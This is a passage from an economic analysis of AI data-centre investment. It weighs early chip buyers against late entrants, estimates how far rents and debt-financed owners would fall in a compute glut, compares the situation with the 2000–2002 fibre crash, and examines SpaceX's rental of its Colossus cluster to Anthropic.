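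The draft also overstates how badly the investment must turn out. It divides $350 billion of spending by a 15% return to estimate that AI companies need about $2.3 trillion of yearly revenue. But a 15% return on $350 billion is about $53 billion a year, which companies would have to earn on top of their costs.

Kshirsagar and Chen consider three possible futures. In the first, models keep improving with more computing, and the companies with the most training capacity stay ahead by having better models. In the other two, models level off, and early companies keep their customers if switching is hard or lose them if it is easy. Kshirsagar and Chen thought models were levelling off and switching would be hard.

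Models have kept improving. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, about 0.8 points a month. It then rose about 1.1 points a month, reaching 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. This undermines the draft's view that models would most likely level off. It doesn't help late entrants, though, because by the draft's reasoning, continued improvement favours companies with the most computing.

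Switching is easy for at least some customers. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that these customers make half of their eventual adjustment to a new model in five and a half weeks. In the 277 applications that the study examined, older models lost share because the applications replaced them, not because applications that used them lost business.

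Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in these data, and they probably switch more slowly. Some may stay with one developer while moving freely between its models, which would help explain why a developer's revenue outlasts any single model. Nobody has published comparable data for these customers, so lasting lock-in is still unproven.

Users' loyalty to an AI model doesn't necessarily help the owner of the chips that run it, since the model's developer can move to another computing supplier when its contract ends. CoreWeave's five-year contracts tie customers to it more directly, but only until they expire. An early supplier also needs spare capacity to benefit from its position. Microsoft had far more business customers than most of its rivals, but lost some of them when it ran short of computing capacity.

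### Engineering experience

Running thousands of chips together is difficult, and companies learn by doing it. They find out how to recover from faults, distribute models across chips and get more tokens from the same hardware. These skills carry over to later chips, so an early buyer may get more out of a new generation than a newcomer does.

The evidence that early buying produces such skills is thin. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much from their training compute as others, after allowing for release dates, but this advantage didn't go mainly to the biggest spenders. Microsoft had the highest estimate, with a line of mostly small models, while DeepSeek's was only 2.3 times that of small developers. The study also found weak evidence that developers of smaller models were more efficient.

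Efficiency also varied greatly within companies. Even after the study controlled for developer and release date, models near the top of the range used their compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom. If experience reliably produced efficient models, one company's models should differ less. These figures cover training only, and no similar study compares how well early and late buyers run their data centres.

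Some experience also goes out of date. Blackwell racks need liquid cooling and connect 72 chips instead of eight, so a company that had mastered Hopper servers still had a lot to learn. A late entrant can hire engineers whom another company has already trained, or rent chips from a neocloud that employs them.

### Apple as a follower

Apple shows how a large company can follow the early buyers without buying many chips itself. It spent about $13 billion on property and equipment in its 2025 financial year, a tenth of what Amazon spent in 2025. In January 2026 it announced a multi-year deal to base its next AI models on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had earlier reported a price of about $1 billion a year. At Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents a year per dollar of servers, $1 billion a year would cover the capital cost of only about $4 billion of servers.

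Apple could wait because it already had the customers. People use its assistant, Siri, on phones they bought for other reasons, so Apple could add a better model later without winning them from a rival. Lieberman recommends this approach for established companies, which can enter once the technology has settled and sell to a large market quickly.

Waiting also had drawbacks for Apple. The company promised a more capable Siri in 2024 but postponed it in March 2025, and it now depends on Google, which also makes phones. Google bought computing early and now earns income from supplying Apple. Apple's approach works only if another company has already built the computing. A cloud company that buys late is in a much weaker position than Apple because computing is the product it sells.

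## What a fall in demand would do to early buyers and late entrants

The case against buying early would be strongest in a glut. Owners can't return their chips, so if customers want less computing than expected, rents can fall far below what new capacity costs. Some early buyers would then go bankrupt, and late entrants might buy their data centres cheaply.

### How far rents could fall

Owners keep renting out chips for any price above running costs, so in a glut rents fall until the least efficient chips shut down. The table uses the running costs given earlier and rough estimates that an H100 does three times as much work as an A100, and a B200 five times as much as an A100.

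| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost per hour | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Running cost per unit of work | $0.40 | $0.13 | $0.12 |
| Rent if customers still need some A100s | $0.40 | $1.20 | $2.00 |
| Rent if H100s and B200s can do all the work | switched off | $0.40 | $0.67 |

In the last row, a $50,000 B200 earns about $600 a year after running costs. The 2024 glut was never that severe, since H100s still rented for $1–2 an hour at auction. Very low rents also attract new customers, so the conditions in the last row are unlikely to persist.

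Rents could fall sharply even if demand keeps growing. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. The 2027 shipments would add 88% to the total from the previous two years. If demand grew by only 50% in 2027, and the price elasticity were 0.5, the rent per chip would fall by more than a third. The fall would be larger if the new chips were faster, and smaller if data centres couldn't install them all.

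### Which owners would fail first

Debt determines whether a chip's owner can survive a bad year, though it doesn't change what the chip earns. Suppose the B200's rent falls to $2 an hour, and customers pay for 70% of the hours. Some owners borrowed the full $50,000 at 7.9% and repay it over five years. One of them has a five-year contract at $3 an hour that covers 95% of the hours.

| Owner | Net rent per year | Loan payment | Cash left |
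|---|---|---|---|
| No debt, hourly rentals | $7,000 | none | +$7,000 |
| Debt, hourly rentals | $7,000 | $12,500 | −$5,500 |
| Debt, five-year contract | $19,700 | $12,500 | +$7,200 |
| Debt, five-year contract, customer stops paying | $7,000 | $12,500 | −$5,500 |

The owner without debt has also made a bad investment, because $7,000 a year for five years doesn't cover the purchase price. But that owner can keep the chips running and wait for rents to recover. An owner who has debt and rents chips out by the hour runs out of money first. Even with a long contract, an owner who depends on one or two customers can fail if one of them does.

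Many owners depend on the same few customers. Parekh reports that Anthropic's computing bill could reach $750 billion in the coming years, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The bill includes $111 billion for Google Cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's cloud and up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If they did, Anthropic would take the first losses, followed by its suppliers if it could no longer pay them.

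*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that $213.8 billion of these commitments depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or give someone a right to cancel. These terms limit Anthropic's risk but make the contracts worth less to a supplier that wants to borrow against them.

### The fibre crash of 2000–2002

Telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers needed. Better equipment then made the surplus much worse. In the mid-1990s, a fibre typically carried one beam of light at about 2.5 billion bits a second. Engineers learned to send many colours of light down the same fibre, and by 2000 a system with 80 colours, each carrying 10 billion bits a second, could carry 320 times as much. Owners could add this capacity by changing the equipment at the ends of the cable, without digging new trenches.

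Global Crossing spent roughly $15 billion on an international network and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. At that price, all its shares were worth about $400 million, less than 3% of what the network had cost. Creditors received the remaining shares, and the original shareholders lost everything.

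The new owners of Global Crossing's network could afford to sell bandwidth at prices that would have ruined the company that built it. They still had to wait for a return, because Global Crossing kept losing money for years before its rival Level 3 bought it in 2011 for about $3 billion, including debt. Internet companies and their users benefited sooner, from cheap bandwidth.

Some of the demand during the boom was not real. Connor, Huffman and Zhou (2026) explain in *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* that telecom companies bought network capacity from each other so that both could report sales. American regulators alleged that Global Crossing had failed to tell investors how much its results depended on such deals, and the company settled a shareholder lawsuit for $325 million.

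Equipment makers also lent their customers money to buy equipment. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* reports that Lucent committed $8.1 billion to such loans, about 24% of its yearly revenue, and wrote off $3.5 billion. The paper, which came out in October 2025, puts Nvidia's investments and financing commitments at about $110 billion, or 67% of its revenue at the time.

That comparison exaggerates the similarity. Most of the $110 billion is a single $100 billion investment that Nvidia had just announced and had mostly not yet paid. Nvidia also tends to buy shares in its customers instead of lending to them, so it can lose its investment but has no loans to write off. The danger in both cases is that a supplier's money can make demand look stronger than it is. Connor and colleagues note that AI deals often link three or more companies, which makes this harder for investors to see.

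A chip glut would differ from the fibre glut in two ways. Running an old chip costs much more than leaving a cable in the ground, so owners will switch some chips off, which will reduce the surplus. But new chips compete with old ones, whereas new equipment made old fibre more productive. The closest equivalent for chips is better software, which raises the output of every installed chip at once.

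### What a late entrant could buy after a crash

Kshirsagar and Chen argue that an AI crash would not help late entrants the way the fibre crash did, because short-lived chips give them no "second chance". They expect financial trouble to appear three to five years after the chips are installed. By then Nvidia would have released two or three more generations. A newcomer who bought stranded H100s in 2027 would face rivals whose chips were four to five times as fast.

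A slow chip can still compete if it is cheap enough. Suppose a new B200 costs $50,000 to buy and $0.60 an hour to run. At Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents a year per dollar of servers, its full cost is $1.97 an hour. The next table shows the most a buyer could pay for an installed H100 with three years of use left and still do the same work as cheaply as the B200 while earning a 10% return.

| New chip's speed relative to the H100 | New chip's cost for the same work | H100's running cost | Most worth paying for the H100 |
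|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $0.99 per hour | $0.40 per hour | $12,700 |
| 3 times | $0.66 per hour | $0.40 per hour | $5,600 |
| 4 times | $0.49 per hour | $0.40 per hour | $2,000 |
| 5 times | $0.39 per hour | $0.40 per hour | nothing |

Kshirsagar and Chen are therefore right about large models, where the newest chips are far more than five times as fast, but an H100 would still be worth buying for small models and some training jobs. All these prices would be lower if new computing kept getting cheaper over the three years.

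The record of old chips also counts against the claim. A100s still rent for several times their running cost six years after launch, and CoreWeave has rented some out until 2029. But those rents come from a shortage, so they show that old chips can remain useful but are a poor guide to what the chips would earn in a crash. Owners might also fail sooner than Kshirsagar and Chen expect. Someone who borrowed to buy Blackwell chips in late 2025 could go bankrupt in 2027, when those chips would be only one generation old.

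Newcomers could also buy the sites from bankrupt owners. The paper cites a McKinsey estimate that 25% of AI infrastructure spending goes to power and cooling and 15% to construction. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, including $14 billion for everything except computing hardware. A newcomer who bought everything but the hardware at half price would save $7 billion, or 16% of the cost of a new site, and could install the latest chips. The time saved might be worth more than the money, since a new grid connection can take years.

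This second chance is smaller than the one after the fibre crash. The most expensive part of a fibre network was also the part that lasted, but about two thirds of an AI data centre's cost is in its servers, which don't last as long. Some old sites would need new cooling and wiring for later racks, and a grid connection is worth less when nobody is short of computing. The buyers might not be newcomers, because Microsoft or Alphabet could probably outbid them.

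### SpaceX and Anthropic

xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk, built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. Colossus had gone into service after only 122 days of work, but SpaceX then struggled to use it.

凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that SpaceX had planned to train its best models on Colossus together with two other sites more than 10 miles away. The connections between the sites were too slow. Colossus also mixed several generations of chips, and in shared jobs the slow ones held up the fast ones. SpaceX decided that renting Colossus out would bring in more than fixing it, and kept its newer sites for its own models.

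Anthropic became the tenant in May 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms SpaceX published in June with those Anthropic published in October, after the companies had expanded the deal.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at the full rate | $1.25bn | about $3.1bn |
| Total if the deal runs its full term | $44–46bn | up to $120.5bn |
| When either side can first give notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
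| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The June deal covered about 325,000 GPUs, at $5.27 per GPU-hour. If each chip cost $40,000–50,000 with its share of the server and network, that rent would recover the price in 11–15 months. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in one quarter before the rental, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to AI. xAI had bought early and could not use all its chips well, but the shortage made them valuable to another company.

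The $120.5 billion in income is far from secure. If Anthropic gives notice as soon as it can, it will owe at most about $19 billion for the months from December 2026 to May 2027. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Together, the two customers provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

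Musk said SpaceX itself had asked for the short term because it wanted to be able to take the computing back. The company told regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. The short term was a reasonable bet during a shortage, but it leaves SpaceX exposed if rents fall.

Anthropic has a strong reason to look for cheaper computing. SpaceX's would cost $3.1 billion a month, which is 46% of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate.

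In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic would not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s. The report is private, but 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) summarises it. SpaceX was offering the H200s to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price of $6.53. It had also cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Neither company had confirmed the report, and Anthropic's reason for giving up the chips was unclear.

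The new rents are still high. At $5 an hour and 70% utilisation, an H200 would earn about $27,000 a year after running costs, assuming those match an H100's. That would repay a $40,000 purchase in 18 months. Kshirsagar and Chen expected this generation of chips to be stranded in 2027. The departure of one tenant, Anthropic, is only weak evidence of falling demand, since the company may be moving to the cheaper long-term capacity it has ordered elsewhere.

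Other signs point to a wider easing. By 24 November, Ornn's prices for the H200 and B200 had fallen 16% and 9% from their November peaks, and its price for the B300 had fallen 24% from mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". According to Parekh, SemiAnalysis expects new American limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia to send more chips to the United States. That extra supply would lower rents even if demand for computing stayed the same.

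### Share prices and rents

Shares in AI companies fell much further than chip rents in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. On 24 November, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6%, and CoreWeave's and Nebius's fell 11% each. Parekh notes that B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August.

Rents reflect what customers will pay for computing now, while share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn over many years. Share prices can fall on good news if investors had hoped for better. The Next Web's *AI bosses say demand is ‘almost unlimited’* gives the example of Samsung, whose shares fell after it forecast a huge rise in profit.

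Debt makes the swings larger. Suppose a neocloud owns chips worth $60 billion and owes $45 billion, which leaves $15 billion for shareholders. If investors lower their estimate of the chips' value by 10%, the shareholders' part drops by $6 billion, or 40%. A 40% fall in a neocloud's shares could therefore reflect a modest change in expected rents.

Falling share prices can still lead to lower rents. AI developers pay for part of their computing with investors' money, so they may have to rent less if they can't raise more. Neoclouds would also find it harder to pay for new chips, which would reduce later supply and help owners who survived until then.
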